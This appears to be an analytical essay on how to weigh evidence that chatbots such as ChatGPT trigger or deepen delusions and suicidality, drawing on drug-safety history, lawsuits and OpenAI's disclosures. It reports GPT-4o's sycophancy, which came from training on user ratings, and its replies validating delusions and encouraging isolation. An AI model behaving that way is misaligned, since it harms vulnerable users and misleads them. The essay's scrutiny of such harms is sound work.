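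Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and say the reports are unverified and cannot show prevalence or cause. Two of the researchers have OpenAI funding for other work and another runs the Human Line Project, so the team has interests on both sides. The collection is still a strong safety signal. It justifies investigation and gives investigators specific things to look for, such as validation by the chatbot and months of use.

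### How often case reports prove right

Nobody has yet followed up early reports about chatbots for long enough to see how many were correct. Venning did this for drugs, by taking the first reports of suspected reactions that four leading medical journals published in 1963 and checking what had become of them 18 years later. Leaving aside five deliberate studies, there were 47:

| Kind of report | Reports | Accepted as correct |
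|---|---|---|
| Immediate or local reactions, or ones already known from another form of the drug | 14 | 14 |
| Other reactions with convincing evidence, such as rechallenge or known pharmacology | 14 | 14 |
| Reactions without such evidence | 19 | 7 |

Case reports were right at least 74% of the time overall, but only 37% of the time when the initial evidence wasn't convincing. Because that group had only 19 reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. Some of the 12 unconfirmed reactions may also have been real but too rare or too hard to study.

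Reports of delusions after chatbot use belong with the 19, because the delusions come on slowly and the best-documented recurrence has too many possible explanations. The reports still deserve to be taken seriously, since a model that agrees with everything seems an obvious hazard to someone prone to delusions. Pharmacology made eight of Venning's reactions predictable in a similar way, but most of those predictions relied on effects that doctors had already seen in people who took the drug or a closely related one. The equivalent evidence for chatbots is mostly about what models write.

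More recent follow-ups are less encouraging, mainly because so few suspected reactions are tested. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes a 2006 study by Loke of 63 suspected reactions from published case reports. After almost six years, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. In the 2024 paper, Loke and colleagues looked at 56 new signals that researchers had found by statistical searches of large databases of reports, and found no confirmation of any of them. For one signal, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, a later study found no link with adverse birth outcomes. Most of these suspicions are untested rather than disproved, but a safety team should not assume that someone else will test them.

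More case reports do not necessarily strengthen a claim of harm. Venning accepted, based on five patients, that degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic, caused Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, because both the disorder and the use of degraded tetracycline were so unusual. Reports that the contraceptive pill caused hair loss kept coming, but Venning did not count them as confirmation, because many women lose hair and many take the pill.

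As with hair loss and the pill, psychosis and ChatGPT use can often coincide by chance. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 5,000 of them had a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 180,000 people a year. Many fewer would have been using ChatGPT intensively while it endorsed their delusions, but there could still be enough of them to account for all the cases in the collections published so far. Repeated press coverage of the same people also makes the cases seem more numerous than they are.

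The pill also shows why reports shouldn't be dismissed just because the illness is common. One of the seven suspicions Venning found confirmed was that the pill could cause heart attacks, which are common without it. The first study to verify this took seven years, and doctors did not generally accept the link until controlled studies confirmed it, 13 years after the original report.

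## What lawsuits can show

Lawsuits can bring out better evidence about a model than any case report contains. A psychiatrist can read a patient's chat log if the patient agrees, but only a court can make OpenAI hand over its safety tests and make its engineers answer questions under oath. However, this takes years, and most of the publicity comes at the start, when a suit consists of untested accusations.

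### The Raine complaint and OpenAI's answer

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they hope to prove. One of the best-known complaints against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. Because the case is about suicide, it is only indirect evidence on delusions. But both sides have publicly described the same chat log, so the case is a good test of how useful a filing is as evidence.

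The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the parents' law firm, quotes the log at length. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of himself that Adam let people see. It added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." These quotations are good evidence of how the model behaved. The firm could include them because the family had searched Adam's devices after his death.

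The firm had no such access to OpenAI. The parents make their claims about everything outside their own experience "upon information and belief", which means they have some reason to think a claim is true but don't know it first-hand. For instance, they rely on press reports for their claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work on GPT-4o into one week.

The complaint also includes counts of how often each side mentioned suicide, 213 times for Adam and 1,275 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's higher count may mean that it kept returning to the subject, but it could also include replies urging him to call a suicide helpline, and chatbots usually write longer messages than their users. The lawyers add that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and they treat the flags as a record of what the company detected at the time. But OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation tool,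 so the lawyers may have run it on the log themselves. In that case, the flags would show only what OpenAI could have detected.

The complaint includes a causal claim that a researcher could test. The lawyers allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in February 2025. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and the lawyers attribute the rise to the change. He may instead have written more because he was becoming more desperate. Comparing one user's activity before and after the change can't separate these explanations, but OpenAI's usage data might. If the new rules were responsible, other users who wrote about self-harm should also have started writing more that February.

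In its answer to the complaint, dated 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

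His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference. They also made him the kind of user whom a bad reply could harm most. The referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time. If there were about 100 referrals, and each came in reply to a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages got no referral.

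OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the quoted excerpts as "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, which protected sensitive material but left outsiders unable to check either account. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision about the rest.

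OpenAI complains that the excerpts are selective, not that they are false, so a safety team can reasonably treat the quotations as genuine but shouldn't treat them as typical. A neutral reader with the whole log could find out whether the referrals became rarer as Adam got worse and how often ChatGPT brought up suicide first, but not whether he would have lived without ChatGPT.

### Complaints about delusions

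Seven more suits followed in November 2025, several of them about delusions. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) describes the claim of Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian with no earlier mental illness. Brooks says he used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into delusions.

The man had used earlier versions of the same product for two years without falling ill, which gives a comparison that most case reports lack. The comparison would be evidence against GPT-4o only if his log showed that the replies changed before his beliefs did. Even then, something else in his life could have changed at about the same time.

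Lawyers also make claims of general causation, which deserve much less trust than the quotations they present. In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers assert that chatbots such as ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", especially if the chatbots seem human. In the footnote, they cite a pilot study of chatbots meant to reduce the psychological burden on young people with cancer.

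### Rulings that don't decide cause

A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a suit before anyone has produced evidence. The judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. A ruling that lets the suit continue therefore contains no finding about what happened.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because her claims concerned specific design features. This ruling is legally important, but it did not require the court to decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

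Headlines can make a procedural ruling sound more significant than it is. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a ruling in a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Judge Richard Seeborg decided only that this suit could proceed alongside a similar one in state court. The executor of the mother's estate had filed the state suit about three weeks earlier, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both suits describe the same events, so anyone counting cases should count them as one.

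Judges also issue emergency orders on limited evidence because waiting could be dangerous. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks. His former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT was fuelling his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A safety team might sensibly have taken the same precaution without believing that ChatGPT had caused any harm.

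A win for OpenAI at this stage would be equally uninformative. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, the suit could end without anyone examining whether ChatGPT encouraged the gunman.

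### The cases against OpenAI in December 2026

California can put similar suits from different counties before one judge, who handles their shared legal questions and documents. Each plaintiff still has to prove an individual injury. In February 2026, the San Francisco court joined 12 suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The court also paused challenges to the complaints and motions about discovery until a coordinating judge took over.

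By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI says, the company would avoid strict liability, the rule that a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if the maker was careful. No reported ruling in the proceeding has decided whether ChatGPT injured anyone.

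Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, expects the suits it filed in October to join the proceeding. Two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them what their lawyers call "AI-induced psychosis". Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that he already had delusions and that ChatGPT deepened them. His suit could at most support the claim that ChatGPT worsened his condition, and his lawyers will have to separate ChatGPT's effect from the ordinary course of a severe illness.

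State governments are also suing. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight October complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the complaints are not eight separate sources.

The October complaints mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. Delusions are one of many examples, along with bad tax advice and the collection of children's data. A state could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without proving that ChatGPT made any particular person ill. These suits may therefore end with large penalties and no finding on delusions.

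### What discovery can uncover

If a suit survives the early motions, it moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This is the stage of a lawsuit most useful to a safety team. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs will probably ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and its records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

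The litigation over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999, shows how much legal discovery can add to the evidence. In a trial published in 2000, more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

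That trial established the danger without lawsuits, but the lawsuits revealed evidence the public had not seen. In 2005, after a Merck memo came out in litigation, the *New England Journal of Medicine* announced that the article from 2000 had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Including them raised the count from 17 to 20, against four in the comparison group. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used court documents to study two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. They reported in 2008 that Merck's analyses from 2001 had shown significantly more deaths on Vioxx than on placebo, and that Merck had not shared those analyses promptly with the regulator or the public.

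These documents were evidence that Vioxx caused harm because they contained trial results. Emails expressing worry would have shown only what Merck feared. Similarly, a message in which an OpenAI engineer calls GPT-4o dangerously flattering would be evidence of what the company knew. An internal experiment would be evidence about cause if OpenAI had randomly given some users a more flattering version, then compared how often their messages and other users' messages showed signs of delusion.

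Even records that OpenAI didn't create for research could help. If some users received the short-lived GPT-4o update of April 2025 earlier than others for purely technical reasons, researchers could compare the two groups. However, a few days may be too short for delusions to develop.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press statement because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can challenge the witness. But it still comes from someone whose employer or family has a stake in the outcome. The documents that become public are also selected. In their petition in No. 5431, the plaintiffs say they expect "terabytes" of data, and the lawyers on each side will show a jury the small part that helps them. Courts often let companies keep the rest secret, so an analyst should find out whether anyone neutral has seen the full set.

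### Expert witnesses and the doubled risk

Lawyers on both sides hire scientists to testify about cause. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge may admit expert testimony only if it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. California judges have a similar duty under *Sargon v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 state supreme court decision whose standard will apply in No. 5431.

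When deciding whether to admit expert testimony, a judge assesses the expert's method, not whether the conclusion is true, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. This makes admission weak evidence for a claim. A reasoned decision to exclude every expert who supports the claim can be stronger evidence against it, because the judge has usually read the studies and explained what is missing.

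In cases about toxic substances, experts often turn a group result into a probability about the plaintiff. Suppose that in one year 10 of every 1,000 people who don't use a product fall ill, compared with 15 of every 1,000 similar people who do. The relative risk (RR), which is the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk, is 1.5. Five of the 15 illnesses among users are extra, so the chance that the product caused any one of them seems to be five in 15, or 33%. In general, the probability of causation is

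(RR − 1) / RR.

At an RR of 2, the formula gives 50%. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not, so some courts have asked for studies with a relative risk above 2. A federal appeals court did this in 1995 in *Daubert*, a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects.

The standard objection to the formula is that it counts only extra illnesses and misses those the exposure hastened. In the example, ten of the 15 users would have fallen ill that year anyway. If the product made those ten ill six months sooner, it harmed them too. It would then be a cause of all 15 illnesses, so the true probability of causation would be 100%, although the formula gives 33%. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland complained in 1999 that the courts' reliance on a doubled risk had turned this error into a social problem. The formula also gives too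 low a figure if a product prevents illness in some people while causing it in others, as chatbots conceivably could.

The formula therefore gives a minimum when the exposure raises the risk, but its figure can be far too high when the relative risk reflects something else. In the earlier illustration, heavy chatbot users had 2.1 times the risk of psychosis only because of early symptoms. The formula converts 2.1 to 52%, so a court that requires a doubled risk would blame the chatbot even though it had caused no harm.

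The result is also an average over everyone in the study. A plaintiff can argue that the average understates his case because he had no history of mental illness and took no drugs. Doctors often reason this way, ruling out other causes one at a time. This works well when they know most of the causes of a disease, but they frequently find no clear cause for a first psychotic episode. A plaintiff who has ruled out drugs, lost sleep and family history therefore hasn't ruled out whatever causes psychosis in other people who have none of those risk factors.

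Nobody yet has a trustworthy estimate of the relative risk of delusions among ChatGPT users, so plaintiffs' experts will probably have to rely on case reports, tests of model behaviour and chat logs. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of expert testimony, based partly on mouse studies, that industrial chemicals had promoted a man's lung cancer. The court found too great a gap between the data and the opinion. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the gap between simulated users and people with psychosis is at least as wide.

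### Settlements and verdicts

Breast implant litigation is the usual warning against treating jury awards as scientific evidence. In December 1991, a federal jury in San Francisco awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who claimed that silicone implants made by Dow Corning had given her a connective-tissue disease. At the time, almost no epidemiological studies had examined the question. In 1994, implant makers agreed to a settlement worth more than $4 billion.

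Later that year, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported five connective-tissue diseases among 749 women with implants and ten among 1,498 women without them, which is the same rate. The study was too small to rule out a doubled risk, since the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.34 to 2.97. Dow Corning had already gone bankrupt by 2000, when a meta-analysis of many more women gave a relative risk of 0.80, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.04.

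The jury may still have been right about Dow Corning's conduct. Most of Hopkins's award was punitive, and internal documents suggested that the company had tested the implants poorly and played down its concerns. Implants can also rupture, and regulators later linked some of them to a rare lymphoma. But none of this showed that the implants caused the disease Hopkins sued over.

Merck settled most of the Vioxx claims in 2007 for $4.85 billion, not much more than the implant makers had offered. Vioxx caused heart attacks, while the implants apparently did not cause connective-tissue disease, so the size of a settlement is a poor guide to whether a product caused harm. Companies also settle to limit their legal costs or to keep documents and executives out of court. Character.AI has settled too (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), and the same caution applies.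 Merck had won most of the Vioxx cases that reached a jury, so a count of verdicts would have suggested that Vioxx was safe, whereas the implant awards suggested a harm that apparently did not exist.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming the mental health of the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta had blamed her difficult home life.

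One proven case of harm would settle general causation, but the jury's standard of proof is too low for its verdict to prove one. Jurors in a California civil case need only find causation more likely than not, and only nine of the 12 have to agree. In ICD 203's terms, their finding could mean anything from "roughly even chance" upwards. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, but those shares are for dividing the damages and don't measure how much of the plaintiff's illness each company caused.

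A verdict is still some evidence to a person who knows nothing else about the case. Suppose juries find for the plaintiff in 60% of the cases where the product did cause the injury and in 30% of those where it did not. A verdict for the plaintiff would then double the odds that the product was the cause, so a person who began at 50% should raise their estimate to 67%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they probably vary with the quality of the lawyers. Someone who has studied the testimony, the internal documents and the published research should hardly change their estimate, because the jurors worked from much the same material and most had less training in assessing it.

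The testimony and documents from the Los Angeles case are therefore more useful to a researcher than the verdict. But they are very indirect evidence about ChatGPT, because they concern feeds of photographs and videos, not a chatbot that can agree with one user's theory for weeks.

### Plaintiffs who answer an advertisement

Law firms' advertisements for clients can distort the databases that regulators use to look for safety signals. Between 2003 and 2011, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration received 2,214 reports of inflammatory bowel disease in people who had taken the acne drug isotretinoin. Lawyers sent in 88% of them, compared with less than 4% of reports about all drugs. Most later studies found no link between isotretinoin and the disease.

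Recruiting plaintiffs can corrupt their diagnoses. In 2005, Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined about 10,000 claims of silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. About a dozen doctors had made nearly all the diagnoses, many of them for companies that screened potential plaintiffs for law firms. Jack concluded that the diagnoses were "manufactured for money".

Publicity also brings in people who really were harmed. The Danish man who thought he could predict the stock market recognised his own experience only after he read a newspaper article, and a legal advertisement could help someone else do the same. But the number of claims then depends on how many people saw the publicity. The growth of No. 5431 from 12 suits to 33 in ten months is therefore no reason to think that delusions became almost three times as common.

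Lawyers also choose among the people who contact them. A firm with limited money will prefer a client with a complete chat log and no psychiatric history. If most plaintiffs fit that description, this may reflect the firm's choices more than whom ChatGPT harms. The most valuable records for each plaintiff are those made before the first call to a lawyer, such as a doctor's note of when the symptoms began.

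## What company disclosures can show

Plaintiffs' lawyers can study the few dozen users who come to them, but OpenAI holds the conversations of everyone who uses ChatGPT. Only OpenAI can count how many users show signs of delusion, or check whether those signs became more common after a model change. OpenAI already uses AI judges to review millions of conversations for bad replies and their apparent effect on the user.

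A company can hold data without examining it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes an OpenAI team that searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. If OpenAI had reported no cases of delusion at that time, the report would have been very weak evidence that there were none. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing material.

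OpenAI also has a great deal to lose, because the answer affects the 33 suits in San Francisco and probably the value of the company. The Associated Press story *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when several states subpoenaed it over user safety in June 2026. An analyst applying ICD 203's source criteria would have to report both OpenAI's excellent access and its strong motive.

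### Admissions, favourable claims and silence

The value of a disclosure as evidence about a claim depends on how much more likely the company would be to make the disclosure if the claim were true than if it were false. In each example in the table, the reader starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true. All the percentages are invented.

| What the company does | Claim in question | Chance it does this if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Reader's new probability |
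|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that its model was sycophantic | The model was sycophantic | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Announces that its new model is safer | The new model is safer | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Publishes nothing about harm | The model harmed users | 80% | 95% | 46% |

A company's admission is strong evidence because companies rarely accuse themselves falsely. A favourable claim is much weaker evidence, since a company would probably announce an improvement even if it had little support for it. Silence is almost no evidence unless the company had an obvious reason to speak. For example, if it promised regular figures and then stopped publishing them, a reader can reasonably suspect that they got worse.

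Admissions need careful reading, because companies usually concede less than headlines suggest. In August, Psychiatric Times (2025) wrote that OpenAI had "finally acknowledged ChatGPT is harming vulnerable users". In the statement it quoted, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable", which is an admission about the model's behaviour rather than about harm to users. A company may also admit only what everybody already knows, which adds no evidence.

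### What OpenAI admitted about GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update described the flattery users had already noticed but also contained new information. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that replies had been "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that sycophantic conversations could cause distress. The statement did not cover what the company had known before the launch.

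OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model learns to produce replies that earn a high score, and OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that score. People tend to reward agreement. OpenAI thinks that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the part of the score that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

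OpenAI also admitted that its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its other tests looked good and users in a small experiment liked it. OpenAI now calls that decision wrong. These are the valuable parts of the admission because outsiders could not have known them.

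The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gives a harsher account than OpenAI's. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when the experiment showed that users kept coming back. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI says such experiments measure both ratings and usage. They differ mainly in how bad they make the decision look, which matters for assigning blame but hardly at all for judging whether the model caused harm.

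OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update could be better evidence than the company's admission. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with users who keep the old one. If OpenAI assigned users at random, as is usual, it already has a randomized trial of the update and could count signs of delusion in both groups. The test may well have been too small and too short to detect such a rare harm, but only OpenAI can check.

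OpenAI's admission is close to conclusive evidence of how the model behaved. It is weak evidence that the model made anyone ill, because OpenAI said only that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns", including about mental health. The admission also covers only the few days before OpenAI withdrew the update, while many of the reported delusions grew over months.

OpenAI's admission also included a favourable claim, that users were back on an earlier GPT-4o with "more balanced responses". Other evidence gives reason to doubt this. In 2026, long after OpenAI withdrew the update, Moore and colleagues found behaviour in their "delusional" category in about half of GPT-4o's replies to difficult conversations. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argues that ChatGPT continued to guide users into mental health spirals after the rollback. His New York Times essay, published in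 edited form as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, adds that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing.

### Signs of distress in a week of chats

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

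With 800 million weekly users, the first two percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare", while Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* treats the same numbers as a crisis. Both descriptions fit, because a tiny share of 800 million is still a lot of people. The figures were bound to produce unwelcome headlines, which is some reason to believe that OpenAI did not inflate them.

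These figures count signs of distress, whatever caused it. The 0.15% includes someone who tells ChatGPT about an existing suicide plan and is persuaded to ring a friend, as well as someone whose suicide plan ChatGPT encouraged. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis deserves its own diagnosis, notes that the 0.07% figure doesn't show whether the users counted had psychosis or delusions associated with AI.

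There is also no population to compare these figures with. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, while OpenAI's 0.07% is about one user in 1,400. The lower rate isn't evidence that ChatGPT protects people from psychosis, because most people with schizophrenia won't reveal it to a chatbot in any given week.

OpenAI could make a better comparison by applying one unchanged detection method to its own data from the weeks before and after it replaced one default model with another. That comparison could still mislead. If the new model contradicts users who describe a delusion, some will stop mentioning it or move to another chatbot, and the number of detected cases will fall even if nobody has recovered.

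### When most alarms are false

Another difficulty is that OpenAI has to detect these users automatically. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is truly in a psychotic or manic emergency. A detector has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of those users, and a specificity of 99.9%, which means that it correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else. Among ten million users, the results would be:

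| | In an emergency | Not in an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 flagged users, or about 8%, are true cases. Using the flagged share as the rate of emergencies would overestimate that rate elevenfold. The detector is accurate by most standards, but ill users are so rare that a tiny error rate among healthy users produces most of the flags.

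OpenAI concedes the problem in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it published neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its own system, and it doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.07% for false alarms. If it didn't, the true rate *r* follows from the flagged share *f*, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*:

*r* = (*f* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* − (1 − *c*)).

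Small changes in the assumptions make an enormous difference. In each row below, the detector flags 70 users per 100,000, which is OpenAI's figure.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases per 100,000 users | Share of flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 67 | 86% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 22 | 29% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 99.99% | 200 | 86% |

The true rate could therefore be far below 0.07% or well above it.

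OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. In mid-2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending some 18 billion messages a week. If those averages still held, each flagged user had nearly four flagged messages that week on average, though the real number could be anywhere from about two to six because of rounding. Random errors would seldom affect the same person twice, so most flags were probably not random errors.

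The detector could still be making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. For example, a novelist writing a psychotic character would trigger it again and again. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that its AI annotator needed many rounds of revision to separate role-play from sincere statements. The annotator agreed moderately well with human readers overall (kappa 0.57), but on one of the 28 behaviours the kappa was only 0.08. The paper recommends "healthy uncertainty" about any proportion that comes from such tools.

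### Sixty-five to 80% fewer bad replies

In the same post, OpenAI said that an October update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis and mania, by the same amount in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the company's "taxonomies", its internal guides to good and bad behaviour.

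OpenAI uses those guides to train the model and to grade it. If a guide rewards recommending a therapist, the model will learn to do so and its score will rise, whether or not users are less deluded afterwards. Readers also need the starting rate to know how large a 65% reduction is. It could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI gave three measures of the improvement in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and they are easy to mix up:

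| Where OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 65% |
| Automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | GPT-4o | 39% |

The first and last rows probably measure different things. If they measured the same thing, the August version of GPT-5 would have been much worse than GPT-4o. For every 100 undesired replies from GPT-4o, the October model would give 61, and the August model would have given 174 (61 ÷ 0.35). The likely difference in measures is a good reason not to quote the largest figure alone.

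OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926 on an automated mental health test, where 1 means that no reply broke OpenAI's policy. The test was hard for the August version by design, since OpenAI says it built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. If two models each gave a bad reply in 10% of conversations, but in unrelated ones, the first would score 0% and the second 90% on a test made entirely of the first model's failures, even though they are equally safe.

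OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and in the same document it reports small deteriorations, such as a rise from 0.49 to 0.52 in the rate of factual errors on one test. These disclosures make selective reporting within the document less likely, but they don't make the test a fairer comparison.

The MIT Media Lab found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to a New York Times article that the lab reproduces. The lab was not a complete outsider, because it had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users. In later tests by Moore and colleagues, a newer GPT-5 model also did better than GPT-4o. The replies therefore very likely improved, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm by how much.

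### Clinicians who agree three-quarters of the time

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. When they judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

How good 71% to 77% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. If each clinician approved half the replies, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80% of them, chance would produce 68% agreement, and the kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI did not publish the numbers needed to tell which case is closer.

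In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5, on eight aspects of safety and quality. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, and it was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists held different views of good care. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged.

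Clinicians can score much more reliably than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured set of questions to score how chatbots handled suicide risk, and their reliability was about 0.77. Adding GPT-4o as another rater barely changed that figure. Well-designed questions may explain much of the difference, and three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession.

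Disagreement among clinicians makes a figure like "8% of replies were unsafe" unreliable, because a different panel might say 25%. It matters less when comparing two models if the same clinicians rate both without knowing which model wrote each reply. OpenAI doesn't say whether its clinicians knew.

### What medicine knows about sponsored research

Drug companies have tested their own products for decades, so medical researchers can estimate how much a sponsor's interest affects the results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, so the results are a better guide than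 the conclusions.

Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding (hiding who got which treatment), so the bias did not come from obviously bad methods. A GRADE panel could therefore find no flaw in a company's methods and still have a biased result. The company may have chosen a weak comparison or a convenient outcome to measure, which those checks aren't designed to catch.

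The Cochrane review had only four papers on harms, the question that matters most for chatbots. The estimate was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the result is compatible with no bias or a large one.

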